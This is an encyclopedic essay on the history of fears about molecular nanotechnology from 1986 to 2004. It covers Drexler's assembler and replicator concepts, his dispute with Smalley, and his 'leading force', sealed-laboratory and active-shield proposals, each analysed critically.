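# Nanotechnology arms-race fears and proposals for global control, 1986 to 2004

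## Molecular manufacturing and the people who worried about it

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products in which programmed machines would place molecules one after another, putting almost every atom where the design called for it. Nobody has built such a system. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described what it might do and what might go wrong, and he worked through the physics at length in *Nanosystems* (1992). From 1986 to about 2004, a small group of technologists, arms-control scholars and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging) argued over how the world could cope with it. Some wanted the democracies to develop it first, some wanted to give up the research, and some wanted one authority over every factory. All of them relied on a few claims about what the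 machines could do.

### Assemblers, replicators and nanofactories

Drexler started from biology. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify. Every living cell runs on programmable machines of molecular size, so such machines are possible. Drexler expected engineers to design new proteins first, then use protein machines to build sturdier ones out of ceramic, metal or diamond. He called the mature version an assembler. It would hold a workpiece, bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, let the bond form and move on to the next. Assemblers could bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", so they could also build more assemblers.

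He thought the whole development would arrive within ten to fifty years, and he addressed the obvious doubts. Heat makes molecules jitter, but the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations because it proofreads its work. Cells are strong evidence that molecular machines can exist, but much weaker evidence that dry machines made of diamond can. Much of the later dispute was about whether the argument from cells extends to such machines.

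Chapter 4 of Drexler's book gives a rough parts list for a replicator, a machine that can copy itself. An assembler arm with its housing takes about a million atoms. With more arms, a reader for the instruction tape, chemical processing equipment and a simple mechanical computer of about 100 million atoms, the total stays under 150 million. Drexler raised this to one billion to be safe. He assumed the replicator would work at one million atoms per second, because a fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules per second. At that speed it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or a little under 17 minutes.

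The population doubles every 1,000 seconds because the copies also make copies. Ten hours allows 36 doublings, which produce 2^36, or about 69 billion, machines. If only the first machine did any copying, it would make 36 copies in that time. The 69 billion machines would together weigh roughly a milligram, if their atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms. But in Drexler's example, the replicators weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 technical survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints the example, including its atom counts.

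Drexler's doubling example assumes that the replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals that supply both its building material and its fuel, and that the last copy finds these as easily as the first did. Drexler knew this could not hold for long, and wrote that the bottle would run dry long before the replicators together reached planetary size. The calculation also leaves out waste heat, which he discusses a few pages later when he considers a flat sheet of assemblers building a solid slab. If they worked fast enough to add a meter of thickness in a day, the heat from each square meter could cook hundreds of steaks and might "fry the machinery". His safety margin therefore covers the size of the machine, but not its chemical supply or cooling. Given a working replicator, the example is a fair account of how growth would start, but it can't be used to predict where growth would stop.

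In the same chapter, Drexler wrote that, with the right design, a replicator would differ from an ordinary assembler system only in its programming. A ton of replicators that could copy themselves in 1,000 seconds could build a ton of something else in the same time. His example was rocket engines, but the same reasoning applies to weapons.

Drexler later moved away from free-floating machines. In letters published in Chemical & Engineering News and introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, he described nanofactories, desktop-sized plants with computers, conveyors and positioning devices, and "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The smallest devices would join molecules into small parts, and larger devices would join those into bigger ones. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes the layout in more detail. Each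 production module would hold several thousand molecular fabricators, and the factory could make copies of itself as well as other products.

Replacing free-roaming replicators with desktop nanofactories would still allow production capacity to grow exponentially. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists capabilities that Drexler claimed in *Nanosystems*, including making a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds and doubling a production system's capital stock in the same time. That is up to ten times slower than the 1986 replicator. Even so, a week contains about 60 intervals of 10,000 seconds, and 60 doublings would multiply the starting stock by a billion billion if materials, energy and cooling kept up. In practice they would run short far sooner, but a few weeks' lead could still give a country a very large industrial advantage.

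### Accident, attack and oppression

Writers on the subject often ran three different fears together. Drexler himself kept them fairly well apart, in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction".

The most famous fear was that artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to eat almost anything, might accidentally escape, spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. This became known as gray goo, although Drexler pointed out that it need not be gray or gooey. Later writers, who preferred the term global ecophagy, tried to calculate how fast it could spread. Drexler's remedy was to engineer replicators that compare several copies of their own instructions, so that they can correct errors and resist mutation. He illustrated the value of redundancy with a bridge that needs five cables, each of which snaps about once a year and takes a day to replace. By his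 calculation, the bridge lasts about ten years with six cables and more than ten million years with ten. The web edition carries a note that a reader found a problem with this arithmetic, but the general point about redundancy stands.

No amount of redundancy protects against someone who builds a dangerous replicator on purpose. Drexler mostly had states in mind. A state that got assemblers first could copy existing weapons in better materials and in huge numbers within days, and could also build designs that its engineers had prepared in advance, including programmable "germs". Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and exotic hardware, but a replicator able to destroy all life would need, in his words, "only a single speck made of ordinary elements". The same reasoning applies to small groups. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation that studied the question in 2015, concluded that the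 technology would probably make it much easier to develop new weapons and to produce them cheaply from a very small manufacturing base. It was less concerned about gray goo, because somebody would have to design such machines deliberately and it was highly uncertain whether anyone could.

The remaining fear was that whoever held the technology could use it to control people without fighting a war. Bombs are of little use to a police force, but Drexler imagined governments using nanotechnology to fill the environment with tiny surveillance devices and to cheaply tranquilize or otherwise modify whole populations. He also argued that states have always needed people as workers and soldiers, which has put some limit on how badly they could treat them. A state with assemblers and advanced AI would not need the workers, and could "simply discard people".

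The remedies conflict. An authority strong enough to stop anyone anywhere from building a weapon would also have most of what it needed to oppress everyone. Leaving the technology in many hands guards against that but gives many more people the chance to misuse it. Knowing which of the three fears each writer considered most serious makes much of the disagreement between 1986 and 2004 easier to understand.

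### The Foresight Institute and its milieu

Drexler was interested in space before he turned to molecular manufacturing. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the magazine Distillations, he helped the physicist Gerard O'Neill build a prototype mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher, and he later sat on the board of the L5 Society, which promoted space colonies. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute near the money and energy of Silicon Valley. Reason's *The Conquest of the Future*, a review of the historian W. Patrick McCray's book *The Visioneers*, names two software entrepreneurs, Mitch Kapor of Lotus and John Walker of Autodesk, as early supporters.

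The Foresight Institute wanted to prepare society for molecular machines before they arrived. *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), an issue of its newsletter, bears the motto "Preparing for future technologies". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, is on the board of advisors, along with Stewart Brand, Gerald Feinberg and Arthur Kantrowitz. The issue describes a plan to freeze tissue from endangered species so that nanotechnology can one day restore them. It also reports on Drexler's ten-week course at Stanford, which drew about fifty students and ended with sessions on topics including warfare and policy. On the letters page, a reader in Michigan hopes that private industry or individuals will make the assembler breakthrough, to which the editor has added "rather than governments".

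In October 1989 the Foresight Institute held its first conference on nanotechnology, for 150 invited participants. According to the institute's anniversary piece *1989*, Drexler opened by warning that the United States had to join in or risk being left behind. Japan's government had already made molecular systems engineering a national priority. Merkle spoke on how to control self-replicating systems. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who eleven years later would call for giving up the research, wondered aloud what anyone could do with a trillion processors.

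Foresight overlapped with a louder group, the Extropians, whose history Hughes (2002) tells in *The Politics of Transhumanism*. Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California, started the journal *Extropy* with T.O. Morrow in 1988. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Drexler spoke at the institute's first conference, in 1994. The movement's principles called for boundless expansion, self-transformation and "Spontaneous Order". More used the last term to mean that free markets produce order without anyone in charge, whereas the state erodes it. The journal ran essays on privately produced law.

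Most Extropians appear to have distrusted government, but Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* seems to overstate this when it says that the vast majority wanted to abolish government totally or almost totally. In a poll of the email list in early 2002, which Hughes reports, 56% called themselves libertarian or anarchist, and another 15% held other views that mostly favored a minimal state. By then More had softened "Spontaneous Order" to "Open Society" and denied that the philosophy was libertarian. Hughes wanted transhumanists to embrace democratic government, so he was not a neutral source, but the poll he reports still found a clear libertarian majority. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom organized the World Transhumanist Association in 1997, which was meant to have room for other politics, and its European members in particular were less drawn to anarcho-capitalism.

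Foresight was a separate organization and didn't necessarily share every Extropian opinion, but the general climate was similar. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *New Dawn Fades?*, describes the politics of Drexler, O'Neill and their backers as largely libertarian and in favor of a small state. Drexler himself wrote in his chapter on dangers that states have "excelled at slaughter and oppression". The history that follows is rather odd because people who trusted governments less than almost anyone had convinced themselves of a danger that seemed to call for more government than the world had ever had.

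### The dispute with Smalley, and a word that changed its meaning

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work, for two reasons. An assembler would need many tiny fingers to control a reaction atom by atom, and because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky to release the atoms they were moving.

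Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003, and Chemical & Engineering News printed it that December with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, and the atoms within the molecule would stay bonded to their neighbors without being gripped. Smalley then shifted to chemistry. He could accept that a machine that worked more like an enzyme would do precise work, but he argued that enzymes need water and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, steel, or most of what modern industry depends on. The Foresight Institute reported this as Smalley coming round, which overstated his concession.

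In his second letter, Drexler argued that controlling the positions of molecules could replace a solvent. Conveyors would bring the chosen reactants together at the right angle and keep everything else away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that could work reliably would make "a very, very short list".

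Drexler had the better of the argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that was not Drexler's. The length of the list was a much better objection, but neither man had the experiments to settle it. Onlookers disagreed about who was right. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and politics, held in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. According to Open Philanthropy, Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, though it gave the question only about two pages. A US National Academy of Sciences committee that examined the question more closely in 2006 identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but held, probably rightly for the time, that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speeds that such systems might reach.

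Money and public opinion were also at stake, though neither Smalley nor Drexler wanted less research. Smalley, a leading advocate of federal nanoscale research, worried that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" would frighten the public away from it. Drexler thought false reassurance was more dangerous, and compared failing to develop molecular manufacturing to "unilateral disarmament".

By then the meaning of "nanotechnology" had changed. Drexler had used the word in the 1980s for assemblers and what they could build. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US federal research program, defined it as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, which includes carbon nanotubes and a great deal of materials science. Congress authorized funding for such research in a 2003 law. According to The New Atlantis, lawmakers still had Drexler's version in mind when they voted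 for the money, but the programs mostly paid for other things. Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray* describes Drexler as "gradually frozen out" of them. He renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". Anyone reading the old arguments has to check which nanotechnology an author means, because a treaty on assemblers and a safety rule for nanoparticles have almost nothing in common.

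### Where the technology stands in 2026

No one has yet built an assembler, a molecular replicator of the kind Drexler described, or a nanofactory. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, the newest overview, Ventura (2026) calls the nanofactory a long-term goal but lists several technologies that did not exist in 1986: artificial molecular machines, DNA folded into programmed shapes, and AI that designs proteins.

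The work closest to Drexler's own chemistry uses scanning tunneling microscopes, which can image a surface and alter it atom by atom. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, first singly and then in patterns. They also built short carbon chains by adding one pair to another. Researchers had already performed individual operations of this sort, but nobody had used them to assemble larger bonded structures in a controlled way. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) covers removal as well as addition, using molecular tools that approached the surface only in a straight line, the simplest path, and it calls atomically precise products "eventual". AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026)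 reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that moves individual molecules to make custom materials.

These results show that Smalley's short list has entries and is getting longer, since a machine can push a molecule against a surface and get the intended bond without an enzyme or water. This is still a long way from placing a billion atoms in the right order, at a million per second, in a machine that then makes another. The Foresight Institute says similarly that the world has caught up with its founder's program on molecular machines, but that self-reproducing systems are still "the frontier".

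## Drexler's 1986 case for keeping the lead instead of banning research

Drexler thought that nobody could stop molecular manufacturing and that the world was not ready for it. In chapters 11 and 12 of *Engines of Creation* he therefore argued that the democracies should build assemblers first, keep a comfortable lead, and use the time to build defenses. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits the book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators.

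Drexler used the term "leading force" for whichever organization or alliance got assemblers first, and he expected some government or group of governments to control it. He then asked his readers to pretend that they, "the good guys, attempting to be wise", could set its policy. He had the Soviet Union in mind as the rival, and he also applied most of the argument to advanced AI.

### Why the leader would need time

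A replicator able to overrun the living world would be far simpler to design than a system able to stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Engineers would also need assemblers to build the defenses, so dangerous replicators would become possible first. Engineers could design some defenses in advance, but Drexler doubted that this would make them ready in time. For a while, someone could build a dangerous replicator that nobody could reliably stop.

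Supporters of a ban hope to prevent that interval from beginning. Drexler argued that a ban would probably fail, and might put the wrong people in charge when the interval came.

### Trying to stop the research

The least demanding strategy is for individual researchers to refuse dangerous work. Drexler rejected it in three sentences, arguing that most people are not researchers and that, in a diverse world, others will do the work that some refuse.

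Drexler gave more attention to local political action because he expected it to be popular. He argued that a campaign could persuade a city, a country or even an alliance to suppress the research, but only where the public has some power over its government. At its most successful, it would take the democracies out of the race and leave a more repressive state in the lead.

Drexler conceded that unilateral nuclear disarmament makes some sense. Bombs can smash an army, but they can't occupy territory or govern people, so a disarmed population could still resist. He thought resistance would be hopeless against assemblers and advanced AI, since an aggressor could use them to seize and rule "even a nation of Gandhis", or to exterminate it. He also worried that campaigns for suppression would use up activists' energy and turn concerned researchers into opponents. He thought people would fall for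 the idea anyway, because local campaigns do reduce local pollution, and a local campaign against a global danger looks like a similar first step.

This is a good argument against expecting safety from a local ban, but a weaker argument that a local ban would achieve nothing. By Drexler's account, the democracies led the world in software and biotechnology. If they had stopped, the whole field would have slowed down, though their lead would also have shrunk. He did not estimate how large the slowdown would be. He did want some "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until defenses were ready, so he disagreed with the campaigners partly about which research to delay and who should delay it.

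### Why a ban would be harder than nuclear arms control

Drexler found a verified worldwide ban more promising, and thought a similar approach might have a chance with nuclear weapons. He saw two reasons it would be much harder with nanotechnology.

One of Drexler's reasons against a ban is that the research has no natural stopping point. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes, which set nuclear technology apart from other activities, so negotiators can define it and, in principle, ban it. Ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits. Wherever negotiators drew the line, every country would have to give up the benefits of the next step. David Forrest's *Regulating Nanotechnology Development*, a 1989 paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that chemistry, protein engineering and scanning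 tunneling microscopes could all lead to an assembler, so a ban would have to cover a large fraction of science.

A limit on research can be useful even if it doesn't follow a natural boundary. Ralph Merkle proposed regulating self-replication, which can at least be defined. But a laboratory that is ready to build a self-replicating assembler has already done nearly all the work. A treaty that stopped everyone at that point would leave many countries one short step from the breakthrough, each unsure what the others were doing.

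Drexler's other reason was the difficulty of inspection. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, so inspectors who miss a few can still limit the size, and therefore the strength, of a hidden force. Replicators would be microscopic and could multiply after an inspection, so limiting the hidden quantity would provide little security. Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that no laboratory, or eventually no hacker in a basement, was about to make a strategic breakthrough. He concluded that ordinary verification would not work and that a worldwide ban was almost impossible to negotiate or enforce.

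I think he ran together the size of the machine and the size of the project.

The effort to develop the first replicator could be visible even if the replicator itself was not. A few pages later, Drexler says that the democracies could not hide such an effort because it would involve too many people for too many years. A closed society would no doubt keep the secret better. Still, his argument about inspection is much stronger for a world that already has assemblers than for the decades before. Forty years on, well-funded laboratories have not built an assembler, and a hacker working in a basement is much further from building one. Inspectors enforcing a treaty might have been able to detect large programs for quite some time, though not forever.

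If peaceful agreement fails, one power could try to suppress the research by force. Drexler argued that this would mean conquering and occupying hostile countries that have nuclear weapons, because no one can verify a ban from outside. The conqueror would then be a major technological power with a record of using force, and it would have to suppress its own research too while constantly watching the whole world. If it ever failed, the threat would emerge in secret, in a world that had forbidden open work on defenses.

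### Racing, balancing and sharing

The opposite course is an all-out effort by the democracies alone. Drexler wanted them to stay ahead, but he thought a secret military program was a dangerous way to do it. They could not keep it perfectly secret, he argued, so Soviet intelligence would learn that something was going on, and its analysts would fear a subtle but decisive weapon, perhaps programmable "germs". Depending on the circumstances, the Soviet leadership might attack while it still could.

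Drexler also did not expect a balance of power to last. During the Cold War, a country could fall several years behind in some technology and still keep a rough military balance. But he wrote that with fast replicators or advanced AI, a lag of a single day could be fatal.

At the doubling time of 10,000 seconds that Drexler later gave for a factory, capacity would double between eight and nine times a day. A country that started a day earlier with the same equipment would have about 400 times the capacity of its rival. But the rival would start to catch up as soon as shortages slowed the leader's growth. A one-day lag would therefore be fatal only if the leader had already designed its weapons and was willing to use them almost at once.

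Drexler then considered developing the technology jointly with the Soviet Union, which he thought was "somewhat more practical than it may sound". He argued that in arms control, each side tries to hinder the other. Within each country, the talks also set weapons builders against people who want fewer weapons, and they depend on the meanings of words that each side has reasons to twist. In a joint project, the two sides work toward the same goal, create engineering jobs instead of abolishing them, and discuss their work in mathematics and diagrams. The results are also easy to see. The United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s and had tentatively planned a space station before relations got worse.

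Drexler's best argument is that verifying a ban on assemblers would require each side's experts to have constant, intimate access to the other's laboratories. Two countries that could agree to this would already be about as close as partners in a joint project, so cooperation would require little more of them than effective arms control.

Drexler still didn't think joint development would be enough. He compared the two sides to gunmen with their weapons drawn, who are evenly matched until one shoots first and removes the other's threat. Unless both sides planned very carefully, joint development would give them fearsome weapons but no defense. It would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents. For these he relied on active shields, automated defenses meant to stop dangerous replicators without being usable for attack, and he said nobody had suggested a plausible alternative.

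### A comfortable lead and a nonthreatening posture

Drexler's own strategy combined parts of nearly everything he had rejected as a complete solution. He argued that the democracies, which he thought were together already in the lead, should stay far enough ahead to proceed with caution, because a leader that feared losing might panic. They should use the time to build trustworthy institutions, first to manage the breakthrough and then to develop the shields.

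Drexler argued that the democracies should keep the initiative while posing as little threat as possible to hostile powers. He admitted that this would be doubly difficult for a side that refused to give up its lead. He proposed institutions that would be as open as their mission allowed, with objectives so hard to change that even opponents could have some confidence in them. He also wanted the democracies to offer the Soviets a part in the work. Even a refused offer would be somewhat reassuring, and if the Soviets accepted, they would have a public stake in success. If the democracies were strong and threatened no government's control over its own territory, he wrote, opponents would "presumably" see no advantage in attacking.

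Mark Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), thought it unlikely that anyone could get such a lead, partly because nuclear weapons would go on deterring attack for a long time. Drexler kept his view in a later book, which Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*. Drexler says there that competitors typically reach a technological threshold years apart, and that fast scale-up would make the resulting gap in power much larger.

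### Isolation and limited assemblers

To use its lead, the leading force would have to work with replicators without letting them escape or be stolen. Drexler thought preventing escape would be easy. Engineers could keep replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. They could also build them with counters that stop them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on synthetic "vitamins" or on conditions found only in the laboratory. He argued that replicators would not evolve around these limits, because random changes make most computer programs fail and would usually do the same to replicators that run on programs.

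By 1990 Drexler was even more confident that accidents could be avoided. In an afterword to the book, he compared a simple industrial replicator to a car, which could not accidentally gain the ability to forage in the wild and refuel from tree sap. He now said that the enormous problem was abuse.

Theft is harder to prevent because thieves are intelligent. Drexler's main idea was to give people less reason to steal. The leading force would distribute limited assemblers, which would make only the products in their programs and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Nobody could reprogram them without special tools that only assemblers could build. People could use them to make cheap houses, cars, computers and medical devices, but not nuclear weapons or dangerous replicators, as long as no limited assembler had a program for those. Supplying these goods would also relieve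 the moral pressure on the leading force to release unrestricted assemblers to a world that badly wanted the goods.

### How a sealed assembler laboratory would work

Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that they could program freely. For them Drexler designed the sealed assembler laboratory, a plug-in computer accessory about the size of a thumb. A nanocomputer sits at its base, and at its other end is a ball made of concentric layers. From the outside in, they are:

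1. sensors that detect any attempt to remove or puncture the surface
2. a thick shell of diamond composite, prestressed so that its outer part is stretched and its inner part compressed
3. thermal insulation
4. a peppercorn-sized demolition charge made of tiny blocks of metal and oxidizer, with electrical igniters running through it
5. a smaller composite shell
6. more sensors, facing the work space
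7. the work space itself, no wider than a human hair

The outer sensors set off the charge if someone breaks in, and the inner sensors set it off if something inside starts to break out. The metal and oxidizer burn in a fraction of a second and produce a gas almost as hot as the surface of the Sun, which destroys whatever is in the work space. There is so little gas that it cools quickly, and the diamond shell holds the pressure. In Drexler's design, each sensor layer consists of many redundant layers, and the protective machinery is about a million times the size of what it guards.

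Fine wires carry power and signals through the layers. The user sees a simulated assembler arm on a screen and moves it with a joystick or a program. The simulation is always right because the computer moves a real arm inside the ball at the same time and uses the result to correct its calculations. Drexler said the space would hold millions of assemblers and thousands of trillions of atoms, which is consistent with his estimate of a billion atoms per replicator.

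People could use the laboratory to test anything, including voracious replicators, and only information would come out. After a public review of a design's safety, limited assemblers would manufacture the product. Drexler valued the pause between design and release because it would give reviewers a chance to catch deadly surprises.

In *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit developed this into a proposed system of regulation. Researchers could make "experimental devices" almost freely in sealed laboratories, but only "approved products" could be made outside. A researcher in Texas could use a laboratory in Maine by remote control. They thought containment would be easy at this scale, because a centimeter of wall around a device a thousandth of a millimeter across is like kilometers of wall around a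 person. They also wanted loose rules, since rules that kept researchers from doing their work would drive some underground.

The plan's weakness is that the sealed laboratories would let information out, including tested designs for dangerous replicators. Nobody outside could build one with only a limited assembler, but Drexler expected some independent group to get an unrestricted assembler eventually. By then, hobbyists and engineers might have spent years perfecting designs for that group to use. However, people building defenses could also have studied those designs, which is why Drexler wanted attackers and defenders to compete in the laboratories. It's hard to say which side would gain more.

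Forrest's paper also exposes a timing problem. He divided the future into four phases: before assemblers, after assemblers but before sealed laboratories, after sealed laboratories but before active shields, and after shields. Regulation would be tightest in the second phase, when assemblers would exist without the containers meant to make them safe to share. This phase could be short, but the leading force could hardly skip it, because assemblers would be needed to make the laboratories' diamond shells and nanocomputers. Forrest said that theft was the primary concern, and recommended close inspection and heavy security. He assumed that the United States would develop the sealed laboratory at the same time as the assembler, which would help, but somebody would still have to guard the first machines by ordinary means.

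### Destroying the records

Drexler also suggested that the leading force could gain time by destroying its records of how it built the first assemblers, or by locking those records away where nobody could reach them. This would "burn the bridge" between ordinary technology and assemblers. He expected the first crude assemblers to be protein machines, which would become obsolete as soon as they had built something better. The leading force could therefore lose the protein designs without slowing its own progress, while anyone trying to follow would have to start from the beginning. The leading force could also divide the work so that hardly anyone knew more than a small fraction of it.

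This seems the least convincing of his tactics. It protects only one route, and Forrest counted at least three. Much of the protein route was also public from the start. William DeGrado and colleagues at Du Pont designed a protein from scratch in 1988, and by 1996 Drexler was pointing to the journal *Protein Engineering* as a sign of progress. Just knowing that assemblers are possible would also encourage rivals. According to *Policy and Prospects*, the next chapter of the 1991 book, nuclear weapons spread from one country to two in 49 months, even though each bomb needed large quantities of exotic material.

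Drexler called destroying the records and distributing safe assemblers "no more than delaying tactics", because the desire for power would keep other people trying. He thought only detailed, universal policing could stop them indefinitely, and that such policing by anything like a modern government would be about as dangerous as what it was meant to prevent.

### What would keep the leading force benign

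Drexler acknowledged how much power these technologies would give the leader. Since nobody could stop them, he wrote, people would have to cope with "a concentration of power greater than any in history".

In chapter 11, Drexler predicts that the leader would have a temporary but overwhelming military advantage and, if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, would likely use it to make sure that no opponent caught up. He doesn't quite recommend this, but his case for the defenses relies on it, because shields would then face only attacks by groups that had gathered their resources in secret, not by a rival with the resources of half a continent.

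This is hard to reconcile with chapter 12, in which the democracies are supposed to reassure the Soviet Union that they won't threaten its control over its own territory. A Soviet planner who had read both chapters could reasonably conclude that the reassurance would hold only until assemblers were built. He would then have the same reason to attack early that Drexler gave when he rejected a secret program.

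To stop opponents from catching up, the leader has to know what is happening in their laboratories, but Drexler had just argued, in discussing verification, that nobody could know this reliably. Assemblers might change that by making tiny surveillance devices cheap, but surveillance on that scale comes close to the universal policing he feared. He relied instead on shields to deal with whatever small groups built in secret. This is consistent, provided that shields work, but it leaves open what the leader would do to its rivals in the years before the shields were ready.

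Drexler looked to liberal democracy for protection against whoever held the lead. He wanted checks and balances, public scrutiny, free speech on technical matters, due process and the rule of law, and he wanted the press, the research community and activist networks to monitor the bureaucracies. He also proposed fact forums, refereed public debates over technical claims, to help governments get their facts right. He pointed out that democratic governments could already blast continents and imprison or kill their own citizens, and that people lived with this because those governments were fairly tame and stable.

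That comparison is weaker than it looks, for reasons Drexler gave. Nuclear weapons are nearly useless for ruling people, whereas assemblers would suit that purpose and, together with advanced AI, would end the state's need for workers and soldiers. A government that has behaved well with nuclear weapons while depending on its people has not shown how it would use assemblers once it no longer needed them.

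Drexler thought democracies suffered more from sloth and incompetence than from evil, and that well-built institutions could make up for the limits of the people in them. His examples were that the Moon missions had no deaths in space and that no one had ever launched or detonated a nuclear weapon by accident. These are impressive safety records, but they are much weaker evidence that institutions can prevent abuse, which by 1990 he considered the real problem.

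Drexler also left the structure of the leading force vague. Several democracies that each held unrestricted assemblers could check one another, but they could also race one another. If a single institution held all the assemblers, it would have no rivals, and the courts and newspapers meant to restrain it would have no comparable power. Drexler named the right principles but said little about what would happen if the leading force stopped following them.

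### Secrecy and openness at the same time

In Drexler's plan, the leading force would hide how it made the first assemblers, perhaps even from most of its own staff, but keep its purposes and methods open to public scrutiny. He wrote that its institutions should be as open as possible, "consistent with their mission", which leaves the leading force to decide how much openness its mission allows.

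Drexler offered a partial answer when he discussed automated missile defenses. He suggested that other countries could inspect key designs, components and production steps to check what a system would and would not do. The builders would not have to give away all their technology, since "know-what isn't the same as know-how". Applied to assemblers, this would mean being open about aims, products and safety reviews while keeping the route to the first machine secret. It also explains how he could say that the democracies could not hide a large project and still expect them to hide its methods.

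The division would be hard to maintain. To be sure that a limited assembler had no hidden program, an inspector would have to understand it in detail, and a good inspector might learn enough to help build one. Dividing the knowledge within the project would make theft harder, but would also make it harder for legislators, journalists and employees to see what the whole project was doing. The leader would also be least willing to show the details to the Soviet Union, the country that most needed reassurance.

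### The plan after the Cold War

Drexler continued to argue against suppression after 1986 and added a reason to begin development early. In the 1990 afterword, he wrote that serious public debate would start only with serious development. He also argued that the sooner development started, the more primitive the tools would be, so progress would be slower and leave more time to think. This argument has some merit, but an early start may also bring the breakthrough forward, and the Foresight Institute was already holding the debate without a development program.

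The 1991 book describes several scenarios in place of rivalry with the Soviets. In one, a coalition of environmentalists, disarmament groups, threatened industries and unions gets the democracies to pass laws against nanotechnology, but researchers have already built primitive assemblers and published the methods. Governments set up secret programs because they can't be sure that others haven't, extremists start their own, and disaster eventually comes from outside democratic control. In another, trade disputes among Japan, Europe and the United States lead to secrecy and then an arms race, with each side secretly planning to strike first. Drexler's 1986 plan had largely assumed that the democracies would stay united.

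In the hopeful scenario in *Policy and Prospects*, the democracies keep their lead but use it differently. Together they hold a decisive advantage, and they use export controls left over from the Cold War to keep critical technology from the remaining dictatorships. They do joint research, which lets them routinely inspect one another's work. Research groups publish their results openly, nobody destroys the records, and it makes little difference who builds the first assembler. Secret military programs fall behind because their researchers can't exchange ideas as freely as everyone else.

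This version is easier to reconcile with public scrutiny than the 1986 one, and it spreads power among several governments. It also relies heavily on export controls, even though the methods are in the open literature and its proponents themselves say that a high school student had built a scanning tunneling microscope for a science fair. They seem to have known the controls would be imperfect, since *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* says it is wise to assume that someone will eventually escape regulation and build new kinds of weapons. It gives the main purpose of regulation as gaining time to build protective systems, which it expects to be by far the greatest challenge.

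## Active shields: automated defense against replicators

Drexler wanted the leading force to use its lead to build active shields, which he compared to white blood cells. Tiny machines would patrol the environment, recognize replicators that did not belong there, and destroy them before they made many copies.

### Testing shields against attackers

Unlike most engineers, people who design a shield have to cope with opponents trying to get past it, as well as with nature and clumsy users. Drexler therefore proposed running both sides of an arms race in miniature, inside his sealed assembler laboratories. Engineers, hackers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems would build threats and defenses and test them against each other to find the minimum a defense needs to win reliably. The best designs would go on to tests in Earthlike environments in space, where a failure could not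 hurt Earth.

Such contests would find many weaknesses, but they would show only that a shield could beat the attackers who took part. Once the shield was deployed, an enemy could collect samples and test weapons on them in private until one worked.

Tests in space would also tend to miss rare faults. Suppose a shield wrongly attacks living things about once a year per million square kilometers. A ten-year test in a habitat of ten square kilometers would have about a one in 10,000 chance of revealing the fault. On Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometers of land, the same fault would occur about 150 times a year.

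### The comparison with missile defense

Drexler used the familiar debate over missile defense to explain how a defense could protect without threatening. In 1983 President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program of research on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Drexler objected that almost any system able to destroy missiles could also destroy the other side's defenses, or keep the other side from putting any up, so each country would have good reason to fear the other's "defense".

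Drexler's alternative was a system that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles. Its sensors would detect a launch, and its computers would judge whether the launch looked like a first strike. Its builders could make it unable to tell whose missiles they were, and no general would command it from day to day. Drexler likened it to a sea or a mountain range, which threatens neither side and gives each some protection from the other. He left open whether anyone could build it before assemblers arrived.

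The comparison explains what he wanted but does little to show that a shield against replicators could work the same way. A thousand missiles rising at once are about as easy to recognize as any attack could be, and a system that ignores everything smaller poses little threat to anyone. A shield against replicators would have to act on small signs, because a single survivor can start a new population, and it would have to pick out its targets from vast numbers of bacteria and dust particles. It would therefore lack the narrow trigger that made the missile shield seem safe.

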